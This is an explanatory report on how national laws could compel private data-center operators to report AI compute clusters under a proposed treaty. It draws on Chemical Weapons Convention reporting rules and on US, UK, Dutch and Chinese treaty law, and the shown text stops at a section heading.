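# National laws requiring private data-center operators to report compute clusters under an AI treaty

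## What an AI compute treaty would ask of a state, and why a domestic law is needed

An AI compute treaty is a proposed international agreement under which states would limit, or at least disclose, the computing hardware that companies and governments use to build and run artificial intelligence. No such treaty is in force. The proposals researchers have published differ considerably, but most include an early step in which each state party (a state that has accepted the treaty's obligations) tells an international organization, the treaty body, about the large groups of AI chips on its territory. Companies, many of them foreign, usually own these chips, and an agreement between governments does not by itself require a company to report them. The state therefore needs implementing legislation, a domestic law that makes the treaty's obligations binding on people and companies.

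### Who owns, houses and rents a cluster

Large AI systems run on clusters, which are groups of specialized chips, often thousands, wired together to work on one task. Researchers commonly measure a cluster's size in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. American export-control rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation. An H100 therefore has a TPP of about 15,824 (989 × 16).

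Several companies may be involved in a single cluster. A colocation landlord supplies the building, power and cooling to tenants, who install their own machines. A cloud provider rents out computing on machines it owns or controls, and its customers may never learn which building their work runs in. The example campus, an invented 30-megawatt building, shows how these roles combine. In Hall A, a foreign cloud provider owns 16,000 H100-equivalents and rents 4,000 of them to one AI developer. In Hall B, 20 tenants each keep a server with 8 H100-equivalents.

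The planning office probably has a data center's drawings, the grid operator knows the size of its power connection, and customs may hold an invoice for its imported servers. These records were made for other purposes. Even together, they don't give the number of AI chips in the building, and they become outdated as soon as the owner moves a rack to another site.

Intelligence agencies can fill part of the gap. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge that data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that agencies can probably locate sites down to around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. On that estimate, a foreign agency would probably find Hall A but could easily miss Hall B, which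 has 160 chips. Even a successful search gives a location and a rough size but not serial numbers.

### The route of a declaration

A declaration is a formal statement of which clusters exist, where they are and what they contain. It is meant to give the state information it cannot observe itself. Suppose the law makes the cloud provider in Hall A the declarant, the company that must file. Its staff list the address, the chip models and quantities, and the serial numbers, and describe how the chips connect. They send this to the national authority, the office the state designates to collect domestic declarations and deal with the treaty body. The authority checks for gaps and oddities, such as a power bill too high for the number of chips declared, combines the filing with those of other operators and submits a national declaration. The treaty body can then compare the national declaration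 with earlier ones and with chip-sales records, and can send inspectors to count the chips.

Private chemical plants already report in roughly this way under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But if the cloud provider leaves out 2,000 chips, the state party makes a false declaration to the treaty body, perhaps without knowing it.

### Article V of the most detailed draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the fullest text available and among the most demanding. It is meant to halt progress toward artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft would ban training new AI models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> total operations and would require approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. Neither rule can be enforced on chips that nobody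 has located, so Article V, on "chip consolidation", covers finding chips and gathering them in known places. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses and leave much of the technical detail to annexes still to be written.

Article V applies to any covered cluster, which the draft defines as a set of AI chips with more computing capacity, or more memory, than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their housings exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to share work. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own enough chips to be covered. Sixteen H100s are also slow by industry standards. Scher and colleagues calculate that, on optimistic assumptions, they would need 7.3 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, the prohibited level.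 Hall A is a thousand times larger. If its speed grew in proportion, it would reach the prohibited level in less than 18 hours.

Each state party would have to locate and inventory its covered clusters and move them into declared facilities within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. By the same deadline, it would have to give the treaty body a register of the chips' locations, types and quantities, their serial numbers or other identifiers where available, and the interconnects between them. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. The facilities would have to be open to physical inspection, and the draft suggests that inspectors might be able to reach any of them within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If a state's chips are in too many places to monitor, the treaty body could require the state to consolidate them further.

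Chips remain subject to the treaty's controls after registration. A state party must give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, domestic or international, and wait for the treaty body's approval, although a separate article creates a presumption in favor of transfers within and between states parties. Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the treaty body coordinates certification of their destruction. Smaller sets of chips may remain outside declared facilities, as long as nobody combines them into a covered cluster or rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring. However, the transfer rule refers to "AI chips" without setting a minimum number, so, read literally, it would apply even to a Hall B tenant moving its one server across town.

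Chips could remain privately owned under the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted. A large data center could keep its chips where they are, under monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their machines into a larger facility and use them remotely. The drafters do not consider this too burdensome, because cloud customers already work that way.

### What the draft leaves to national law

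Nearly every duty in Article V falls on "each Party" or "Parties", meaning states. The article mentions domestic authorities once, as officials whom monitors may accompany. It does not specify which company must hand over the serial numbers, which office receives them or what the penalty is for refusing.

Scher and colleagues give three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building as an example of a covered cluster. Hall B has twenty servers of that size, each owned by a different tenant. Each server is half the threshold amount, so the hall holds ten times the threshold in total. No tenant knows what the other nineteen have installed. The landlord knows the tenants and their power use but may have no right to open their racks. The state must still register the hall, so domestic law has to determine who provides the information.

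The commentary on that law is brief. Scher and colleagues write that states "can legally require reporting" of clusters above 16 H100s, and they expect verification to rely on both existing and new legal powers. They cite two American precedents for binding private industry. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which the Department of Commerce supplemented with regulations, and it amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. For the physical concentration of chips, they point to eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. They also caution that precedents in general show that a mechanism is feasible but do not guarantee that it will work for AI.

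This brevity is reasonable, because constitutions differ and a treaty that prescribed one form of statute would suit few of its members. Scher and colleagues note that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also left the specifics of inspection to arrangements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. But their timetable makes the omission a problem, because a legislature can hardly pass a law, set up a national authority, issue forms and give companies time to complete them within 120 days. The United States did not pass its statute for the Chemical Weapons Convention until the year after the convention took effect. In practice, the domestic law would have to be ready before the AI treaty entered into force.

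Scher and colleagues consider a staged alternative, in which states declare and centralize sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within the first 10 days and those above 10,000 within the next 30. Staging would ease the load on inspectors but would not help a legislature, because the first deadline would come sooner and the plan works only if the government already knows where the largest sites are. Scher and colleagues also object that staging gives states more opportunity to hide chips.

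A standing duty to report seems hard to avoid. The draft's commentary mentions other tools: sales records, interviews with technicians who know how data centers are built, and police investigation where officials suspect smuggling or concealment. These are useful for finding a company that has failed to report, but poorly suited to producing a complete register every 90 days. A sales record identifies a buyer and a date, while the treaty body wants to know where the chip is now and what it is connected to, which the operator routinely knows.

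### Proposals that ask for less

Other researchers have described obligations that would fall on fewer companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research organization RAND, covers only the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, so Hall A would be in scope but Hall B would not. The verifier would check that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centers or hidden ones. "Declared" here means self-reported, preferably through technology that keeps models, data and code confidential.

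The burden falls on fewer companies, though it may be heavier for each, because a declaration of use reveals more about a business than a list of hardware does. Baker and colleagues also find that the technical checks they describe, built into chips or attached to them, could probably be circumvented until substantial further research and development is done. Whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence need less preparation, so an early treaty would depend heavily on these sources and on companies' own reports.

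Under the approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), states would first establish where chips are at one point in time, either through self-reports and physical inspections or by monitoring chip factories. They would then track the chips with cameras or on-chip location features. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers because the supply chain is narrow, covert buildings may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so several modest clusters might together do the work of a large one. A domestic law that registered buildings but ignored the movement of chips between them would miss this kind of distributed training.

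The paper also describes "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a registry of what its chips have done. Over 90 days, 16,000 chips provide about 34.6 million chip-hours. The operator of Hall A would give outsiders a checkable account of enough of those hours to show that too few remained for a prohibited training run. The paper is written with rival governments in mind and lists verification under domestic regulation as a subject that needs further work.

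Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, has proposed an international agency that would harmonize domestic rules on AI. His proposal centers on national law and assumes that the states involved have rules to harmonize.

### Treaty-making as of December 2026

The main binding international agreement on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and contains no duty to report computing hardware. In the United States, federal policy toward AI developers relies largely on voluntary commitments, which give officials no power to demand a list of clusters. Export controls are a partial exception. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese entities can rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions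 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such controls govern who may buy or use a chip, and fall far short of creating a national inventory.

The most important talks are between the United States and China, which would be the first two members of the executive council in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The name may mislead readers of the draft treaty, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. A duty to warn of an incident would be much narrower than a duty to list hardware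 when nothing has gone wrong. By November, the plan for the dialogue included sharing methods of testing AI (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain the technology, while Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They should next meet in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). None of the commitments reported so far includes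 declaring compute clusters.

Researchers are meanwhile working on what a later agreement might verify. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the two countries could turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that each can check. They think some of the available mechanisms are less developed than others, and they expect that workable arrangements will need testing and will have to involve public authorities and the companies that run the machines.

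## How the Chemical Weapons Convention gets declarations from private companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It is probably the closest existing model for the domestic law that an AI compute treaty would need. Many chemicals that can go into a weapon also go into plastics, insecticides and ballpoint-pen ink, and private companies make them in large amounts for ordinary customers. Its treaty body, the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, needs to know where these companies' plants are and roughly how much they produce. Governments collect this information from the companies under national law and pass it to the OPCW.

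### What Articles VI and VII require

*Article VI Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*, in the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives each state party the right to make, use and trade toxic chemicals for any purpose the convention does not prohibit. Each state must adopt "the necessary measures" to ensure that nobody on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control, uses them for prohibited purposes. It must also open certain chemicals and facilities to verification and give inspectors access. It must make an initial declaration within 30 days of the convention taking effect for it, and further declarations every year. The OPCW must avoid undue intrusion into lawful chemical work.

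*Article VII National Implementation Measures*, on the same site, covers national law. A state party must prohibit people and companies within its jurisdiction from doing anything the convention forbids states to do, make violations a crime, and extend that criminal law to its nationals abroad. It must also designate or establish a national authority and inform the OPCW of the laws and administrative measures it has adopted. Outsiders can then check whether a state that promised declarations has a law that enables it to obtain them.

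Neither article directly obliges a company to file anything. The criminal law that Article VII calls for covers prohibited activities, such as making a weapon, and failing to file a declaration is not one of them. The duty to report rests on the state's general obligation to adopt the measures it needs to meet its commitments, which include declaring its plants. This wording gives each legislature wide discretion. An AI treaty could easily be more explicit, with one sentence obliging each state party to compel operators to report.

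### What a national authority does

States have wide discretion over how they set up their national authorities. According to the OPCW, one or two people inside a ministry can be enough for a country with no chemical weapons and little industry to declare, while a country with a large industry may need a standalone agency. Some authorities handle everything themselves, and others mainly pass information between the OPCW and the departments that have the relevant powers. Governments starting from nothing can use the OPCW's *Model Decree on the Establishment of a National Authority*, a template with blanks for the numbers and dates of their national laws.

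The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019) describes the daily work of a national authority. A good authority looks for plants that ought to declare, using trade flows and any other data it can get, and explains the rules to companies that may not know they are covered. It compares declarations with other sources and resolves discrepancies before sending anything to the OPCW. Afterwards it answers the OPCW's questions about late, incomplete or inconsistent filings. It also prepares companies for inspections.

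The framework lists submitting declarations as an obligation, but most of the work of searching for companies and checking what they report as best practice. An AI treaty should arguably require the checking, because without it anything a company omits will also be missing from the state's declaration.

### Which plants must report

The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how widely legitimate industry uses them. A fourth group covers factories that make unlisted organic chemicals. The thresholds for declarations come from the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which FAS reproduces. American regulations repeat these thresholds, and *Part 716*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that also runs export controls, adds the inspection rules.

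| Tier | Typical lawful uses | Declaration required above | Routine inspection possible above | Minimum notice; maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Some research, medicine and protective work; almost no industrial use | 100 grams a year in total | 100 grams | 24 hours; set by an agreement for the site |
| Schedule 2 | Flame retardants, dyes, inks, insecticides | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours; 96 hours |
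| Schedule 3 | Plastics, resins, pesticides, batteries | 30 tonnes of one chemical | 200 tonnes | 120 hours; 24 hours |
| Other chemical production facilities | Acetone and many other common products | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes in total | 120 hours; 24 hours |

The declaration threshold is often lower than the inspection threshold, so the OPCW learns about many plants that it will never routinely inspect. The Schedule 2 rules cover companies that process or consume a chemical as well as those that make it. The ordinary factories in the last row matter because of what their equipment could produce, and phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine have a special rule because nerve agents and mustard gas contain some of these elements. These factories most resemble the typical data center, which is also a general-purpose facility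 operating lawfully.

In the United States, companies in all four tiers report the previous year's activity by February 28. Under the eCFR's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 714*, a Schedule 3 producer must also declare by September 3 what it expects to make the following year. If it later plans additional activity that the rules cover, such as production at a new plant, it must file again at least 15 days before starting.

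### One American factory's year

The United States took about 32 months after ratifying the convention to set up the reporting system for its private industry, although Article VI allows 30 days for a first declaration. It ratified the convention on April 25, 1997, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's proposed rule, *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* (1999). The first binding version of the regulations appeared on December 30, 1999, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006), published by that bureau's successor, the Bureau of Industry and Security.

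A hypothetical factory that makes 5,000 tonnes of acetone a year for sale would have to report, but the government might not tell its managers so. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 711*, companies must work out their own duties from the rules, although a company unsure about a chemical can ask the bureau for a written ruling, which it gives within 10 working days. The factory's managers wouldn't need one, because the bureau's *Part 715* lists acetone as an example of a chemical covered by the reporting rules. Plants that make only hydrocarbons are exempt, but acetone contains oxygen, so it isn't a hydrocarbon. A company that only distilled acetone made elsewhere would have nothing to declare.

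The owner, the operator or a senior manager is responsible for the filing. One of them signs the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Unscheduled Discrete Organic Chemical Certification Form* (2004), which states that the information is true and complete "to the best of my knowledge and belief". The attached declaration is two pages long. On it the company gives:

- the names and telephone numbers of the owner and operator;
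- the street address, and the latitude and longitude to the second;
- a person whom the bureau can reach at any hour about an inspection;
- up to five codes for the kinds of product the chemicals go into;
- the approximate number of plants on the site that make such chemicals;
- a tick in one of three boxes for total output.

The acetone factory would tick the middle box, for output between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes. It would not have to name acetone or report its exact production.

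The form for 2026 is due by February 28, 2027. If nothing changes the next year, the company can send a shorter "No Changes" form. If its output moves into a different range, it has 15 days to amend the declaration. It has 30 days to report a new contact person or owner. A site whose output has dropped below 200 tonnes can file by December 15 so that it is no longer open to inspection at the start of the next year.

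Part 715 also covers factories sold partway through a year. The buyer and seller may file separately, each for the months it owned the factory. Both must file even if neither passed 200 tonnes alone, and the bureau then adds their figures. If the total is below the threshold, the bureau returns the forms and keeps no copies. Without this rule, a factory that passed the threshold could go undeclared in the year it was sold.

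Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 721*, the company must keep the records supporting its declaration for five years. Because the site is open to inspection, the records must be kept there or be electronically accessible from there. The bureau can also write to any company subject to the rules to ask about its chemicals, and the company has 30 working days to reply. Willfully failing to submit a required report is a violation under the State Department's *§ 103.5*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile.

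### From Washington to The Hague, and back to the factory

The State Department is the US national authority, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 710*, and the Commerce Department collects the forms. The United States sends its declaration to the OPCW within the first 90 days of the year, so officials have about a month after the February deadline to check and assemble it. The OPCW receives information about each declared site, but not individual figures for companies that only import or export the chemicals. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 714*, for example, officials combine all reports of trade in a Schedule 3 chemical into national totals for each partner country.

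These totals allow a check that does not depend on any one company's honesty. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires every state party to declare its imports and exports by country. If one state declares exporting 40 tonnes to another, which declares importing only 25, the OPCW can ask both about the 15-tonne difference. The same comparison should work for trade in AI chips, provided that exporting and importing states count the same products.

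An acetone factory with an output above 200 tonnes may also receive inspectors. Under Part 716, the OPCW must give the State Department at least 120 hours' notice before they arrive. The State Department then aims to notify the owner and operator within six hours, and the bureau asks whether the company consents to the inspection. If the company has not agreed within four hours, the bureau applies for an administrative warrant.

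Managers spend up to three hours briefing the inspectors on safety, layout and processes. The inspectors can then look at reaction vessels, feed lines and waste treatment, examine records, interview staff and take samples. A Commerce Department team escorts them. They check that the site's activities match its declaration and that the site contains no Schedule 1 chemical. They have 24 hours, unless they and the leader of the American team agree on an extension. If their final report leads the bureau to require a correction, the company has 45 days from receiving the bureau's letter to amend its declaration.

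### The Canadian and Indian designs

Canada's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (1995) is much shorter. Section 11 requires anyone who makes a discrete organic chemical, a legal category that includes acetone, or who handles scheduled chemicals to give the national authority "the prescribed information, at the prescribed time and in the prescribed form". The section contains no tonnages, deadlines or forms, since regulations can supply these. A minister may designate any part of the federal administration as the national authority. International inspectors may enter any place reported under section 11, but officials need a warrant if the occupant refuses.

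This design has some appeal for computing, where a threshold written into a statute could be out of date before the next election. Canada also approved its act early, in July 1995, nearly two years before the convention took effect. The design's drawbacks are that a company cannot tell from the act what it will have to report, and that a legislature may hesitate to give a minister so much freedom.

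The Canadian act also binds the federal and provincial governments. The American regulations exempt facilities of the Defense and Energy Departments, and those of other federal agencies that choose to be exempt. The Energy Department owns some of the world's largest supercomputers, so an AI law with the same exemption would need a separate arrangement for declaring them.

The explanatory statement for India's law, on the legal database Indian Kanoon, proposes an additional step, compulsory registration for everyone engaged in relevant chemical activities. It also makes the national authority responsible for checking that declarations are accurate, consistent and complete. A register helps officials follow up on missing declarations, because a system based purely on self-assessment identifies only the companies that have already come forward.

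### The nuclear parallel

Private companies also report under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can add to its nuclear safeguards arrangements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. It extends a state's declarations beyond nuclear material to related activities, such as making parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, so an engineering company that never handles uranium may have to report. In the United States, the Commerce Department collects these reports too. The headings of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 782*, much like those of Part 711 for chemicals, cover who must report, compliance reviews, help for companies unsure of their duties, and where to get and send the forms. An office that already runs one such system could probably add another for AI chips without starting over. Reporting by equipment makers is also a useful model, because a national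 authority could compare reports from chip makers and importers with operators' declarations.

### How well the model fits computing

Several features of this system would transfer easily to compute reporting. Tiers would let a state demand detailed information from the operator of Hall A in the example campus and a short form from the tenants of Hall B. A single office in each country would suit both the treaty body and a cloud provider with sites in a dozen countries. Perhaps the most valuable feature is that reporting is a routine part of lawful business. The acetone company files its form without being under suspicion or having to admit wrongdoing. A cloud provider would accept a similar form more readily than one designed for suspected weapons sites.

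The convention's yearly calendar suits an AI treaty poorly. The acetone declaration covers the amount a factory made last year, and the factory will still be there when the inspectors come. An AI treaty mainly concerns existing machines, which owners can move. If Hall A opened in January 2027 and followed the acetone calendar, the treaty body would first learn of it around the end of March 2028. By then the hall could have completed roughly 600 training runs at the level that Scher and colleagues' draft would prohibit, which is why the draft calls for a new register every 90 days. The Schedule 3 rule on extra activities is a better starting point because it would require the operator to file before switching the machines on.

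Chemical regulations track movement closely only for Schedule 1 chemicals. A company must notify the bureau 45 days before importing or exporting one, with a shorter period for tiny medical shipments of the toxin saxitoxin. This rule disrupts little commerce because these chemicals are hardly traded. But AI chips are a mass-market product, and even the 14 days' notice in the draft AI treaty would affect many ordinary sales and repairs.

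The definition of a site is more difficult to adapt. Under Part 710, a plant site is a group of plants under "one operational control". Hall A fits well enough because it has one operator. In Hall B, 20 tenants each control one server, so a law that copied the chemical definition would treat the hall as 20 tiny sites rather than one cluster. Each tenant could instead report its 8 H100-equivalents, and the national authority could add them up. The bureau already does this with tonnages when a factory changes owners mid-year, since the buyer and seller may not know each other's figures.

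Chemical law can also ignore some splitting of production between plants. Under Part 714, the 30-tonne threshold for a Schedule 3 chemical applies to each plant on a site. Seven neighboring plants could each make 29 tonnes of phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics, and none would have to declare its production, though the total would be 203 tonnes. Production at factories in different towns is never added together, because what matters under the convention is what each factory could make. Clusters at different sites can share a training run, so a compute law would have to make operators report the connections between clusters as well as the chips in them.

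Inspectors can learn less from AI chips than from a chemical plant. Making a Schedule 1 chemical may leave traces in pipes and waste that inspectors can sample, and a factory's operator normally knows what it makes. A chip looks the same after a prohibited training run as it does after a month of answering customer-service questions. The evidence is in logs and stored files, which someone can delete, and a cloud provider may not know what a developer renting its chips is training. Declarations modeled on the Convention's could establish how many chips exist and where they are, but would reveal much less about their use.

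The convention's list of chemicals was first changed in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). A list of AI chips would need revision every year or so. If each revision required a diplomatic conference, the list would soon cover the wrong machines.

### Whether to copy it

The best argument for the model is that it places only a modest burden on companies. A compliant manufacturer fills in two pages a year, does not have to disclose its exact output, and may have to host inspectors for a day. No factory in the last two tiers can receive more than two routine inspections a year, and the United States can receive no more than 20 a year in those tiers combined. Companies must also report what each inspection cost them, so the government can see whether the burden is growing. An AI law with similar limits would be easier to pass than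 one that gave officials unlimited access to data centers.

Those limits are also the main argument against it. Twenty visits a year are few for an industry as large as America's, and the system relies heavily on companies to identify themselves and report truthfully. The regulations do not show how many factories never file. Missing declarations may be tolerable for acetone, because a factory that fails to file is usually still only making acetone. But an undeclared AI cluster could do everything the treaty was written to prevent while operating exactly like a declared one.

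Besides routine declarations, the convention provides for challenge inspections, which can reach undeclared sites. The OPCW has to give the United States only 12 hours' notice before its team arrives in the country, and the inspection can last 84 hours. A state that copied the two-page form into an AI law without a comparable inspection power would leave out the part of the chemical system designed for companies that do not fill in forms.

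## Finding the domestic legal authority to compel reporting

A government drafting a reporting law must first choose whether to ask the legislature for a new statute or issue an order under powers it already has. An order is much faster, because officials who find a suitable power can send out a questionnaire within weeks. That matters if the treaty allows only 120 days, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. But an order can require only what the existing power allows, which an earlier legislature granted for some other purpose, and the next government can easily withdraw it. A statute may take years, but the legislature can write it to fit the treaty and specify who files, how often, and whether officials may send the filings abroad.

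### Where a treaty can bind a company directly

In some countries, a ratified treaty can become domestic law without further legislation. Lawyers call a treaty provision self-executing if courts can apply it directly. Under Articles 93 and 94 of the Dutch constitution, published treaty provisions bind everyone if their content is suited to doing so, and they override conflicting statutes. In 2014 the Dutch Supreme Court applied this rule to the World Health Organization's tobacco convention and struck down an exemption that let small cafés without staff permit smoking. The convention addresses its duty to protect people from smoke in indoor public places to "each Party", but the court found the duty precise enough to apply directly.

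A reporting duty would be harder to apply directly from a treaty. If the treaty requires the state to supply a register of AI chips, a Dutch judge cannot tell whether the landlord, the cloud provider or the tenant owes the government the numbers. Nor could the judge punish a failure to report, because Dutch law requires a statutory basis for a criminal penalty. The Netherlands passed an implementing act for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1995, even though its constitution allows some treaty provisions to bind people directly. An AI treaty could make the duty easier to apply in countries like the Netherlands by including an article addressed to companies, such as "every operator of a covered cluster shall file a declaration". National law would still have to supply the penalties.

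The United Kingdom takes the opposite approach. Ministers negotiate and ratify treaties, Parliament has a limited power to object, and a ratified treaty changes nobody's legal duties until Parliament passes an act. The House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed this in 1989 when it held that creditors of the collapsed International Tin Council could not rely on the treaty that had created it. British practice is therefore to legislate before ratifying. Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons Act in April 1996, and the government ratified the convention the following month. The act allows a minister to demand the information Britain needs for its declarations under the convention. Legislating first would suit an AI treaty with short deadlines.

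China's constitution has no general rule on whether treaties apply directly in its courts. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, ratifies important treaties and can pass statutes to carry them out. The State Council, China's cabinet, can also issue administrative regulations, which bind companies without a vote in the legislature. In December 1995, about 16 months before China finished ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, the State Council issued regulations that require companies handling controlled chemicals to report data and accept inspection. A ministry then wrote the detailed rules.

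Beijing could probably do the same for compute clusters, and quickly. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology houses China's office for the Chemical Weapons Convention and also licenses commercial data centers, so it already has experience with both. But under China's Legislation Law, only a statute, not a regulation, can create a crime or authorize the expropriation of private property. The State Council could impose fines on its own authority for a missing declaration, but prison sentences, or a program to seize and consolidate privately owned chips, would need the legislature.

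### Two ways for the United States to join

The United States Constitution lets the president make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present agree. With all 100 voting, 34 senators can block it. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, seven more than the minimum. Two years later, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty received 48 votes and failed.

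The president can instead submit an agreement to both houses as ordinary legislation. This is called a congressional-executive agreement, and it needs a simple majority in each house, although opponents in the Senate can usually force supporters to find 60 votes to end debate. The United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement this way. President Nixon also used this route for arms control in 1972, when he sent the interim agreement on offensive missiles to both houses, which approved it by joint resolution. He sent the accompanying treaty limiting missile defenses to the Senate alone.

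The second route has a practical advantage for compute reporting because Congress can approve the agreement and require companies to report in the same act. With a treaty, the president must win the Senate vote and then get implementing legislation through both houses, which can take a long time. Congress passed the chemical-weapons statute in October 1998, 18 months after the Senate approved the treaty.

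Senators may object that an agreement approved by a majority deprives the minority of its constitutional veto. The Senate has more than once attached declarations to arms-control treaties stating that later agreements with significant military effects should also be submitted as treaties, but a federal arms-control statute allows either a treaty or an act of Congress to authorize arms limits. In 2001, a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit arguing that the North American Free Trade Agreement should have been approved as a treaty, ruling that this was a political question that judges should not decide. A compute agreement approved by both houses would probably survive a similar lawsuit, but the Senate minority might resent it from the start.

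### Why ratification would not be enough

The Supreme Court explained the difference between an international promise and a domestic law in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. The police had not told him that he could contact his consulate, though a treaty required them to. Mexico sued the United States in the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2004 that American courts had to reconsider the cases of Medellín and 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum directing state courts to comply, but Texas refused.

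The Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three, and Texas executed Medellín that August. The Court accepted that the United States had an international obligation to obey the ruling. But the United Nations Charter says only that each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and the majority read this as a commitment by governments to take further action, not as an instruction to judges. The president could not make the ruling binding in domestic law himself, because only Congress can turn a treaty that is not self-executing into domestic law.

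The draft by Scher and colleagues also imposes its duties on states, so an American court would very likely read it the same way. Suppose the Senate approved the treaty and the president then wrote to Hall A's owner demanding serial numbers. The owner could refuse without breaking any law, which would leave the government with no penalty to impose and the United States in breach of the treaty. Rewriting the article to impose duties on operators might not help, since the Senate often attaches a declaration that a treaty is not self-executing, and the prevailing American view is that a treaty cannot create a federal crime without a statute.

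### What Bond decided

Congress can legislate only within the powers the Constitution gives it, and a prosecution under the chemical-weapons statute raised the question of whether a treaty can expand those powers. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that a friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. Over several months she spread two toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob, hoping to give her a rash. The friend suffered one minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon.

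In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices voted to overturn the conviction, but for different reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, held that the statute did not cover what Bond had done. States normally deal with local assaults, and the Court would not assume that Congress meant to take over that work unless the statute made this clear. The other three thought the statute plainly covered her conduct but was unconstitutional as applied to her.

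The majority therefore did not decide whether Congress may pass laws to carry out a valid treaty even where it would otherwise lack the power. The Court had suggested that it may in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), a case about a treaty protecting migratory birds, and *Bond* neither overruled nor endorsed that decision. *Bond* also did not change the chemical industry's reporting duties.

A compute law shouldn't need the treaty power, because Congress can regulate interstate commerce, and a company that buys imported chips and rents them to customers across the country is engaged in it. In *Bond*, the government had dropped its commerce power argument in the lower courts, so the justices did not rule on it. A careful drafter would state in the act that it rests on the commerce power as well as the treaty, and would define covered clusters clearly so that no court has to guess whether Congress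 meant to include a university laboratory or a hobbyist.

Litigation over the Corporate Transparency Act, a 2021 law requiring companies to report their true owners to the Treasury, suggests that the wording of a reporting duty can affect whether courts uphold it. In 2024 a federal court in Alabama held that the act exceeded Congress's powers, partly because it applied to companies simply for being registered. Courts elsewhere disagreed. A duty that applies to anyone who operates a large cluster commercially would avoid this problem because it regulates an economic activity.

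Federalism also limits Congress, which under *Printz v. United States* (1997) cannot order state officials to administer a federal program. State utility commissions and planning offices know a lot about data centers, but the federal government would have to pay or persuade them to share that information.

### Searches, speech and property

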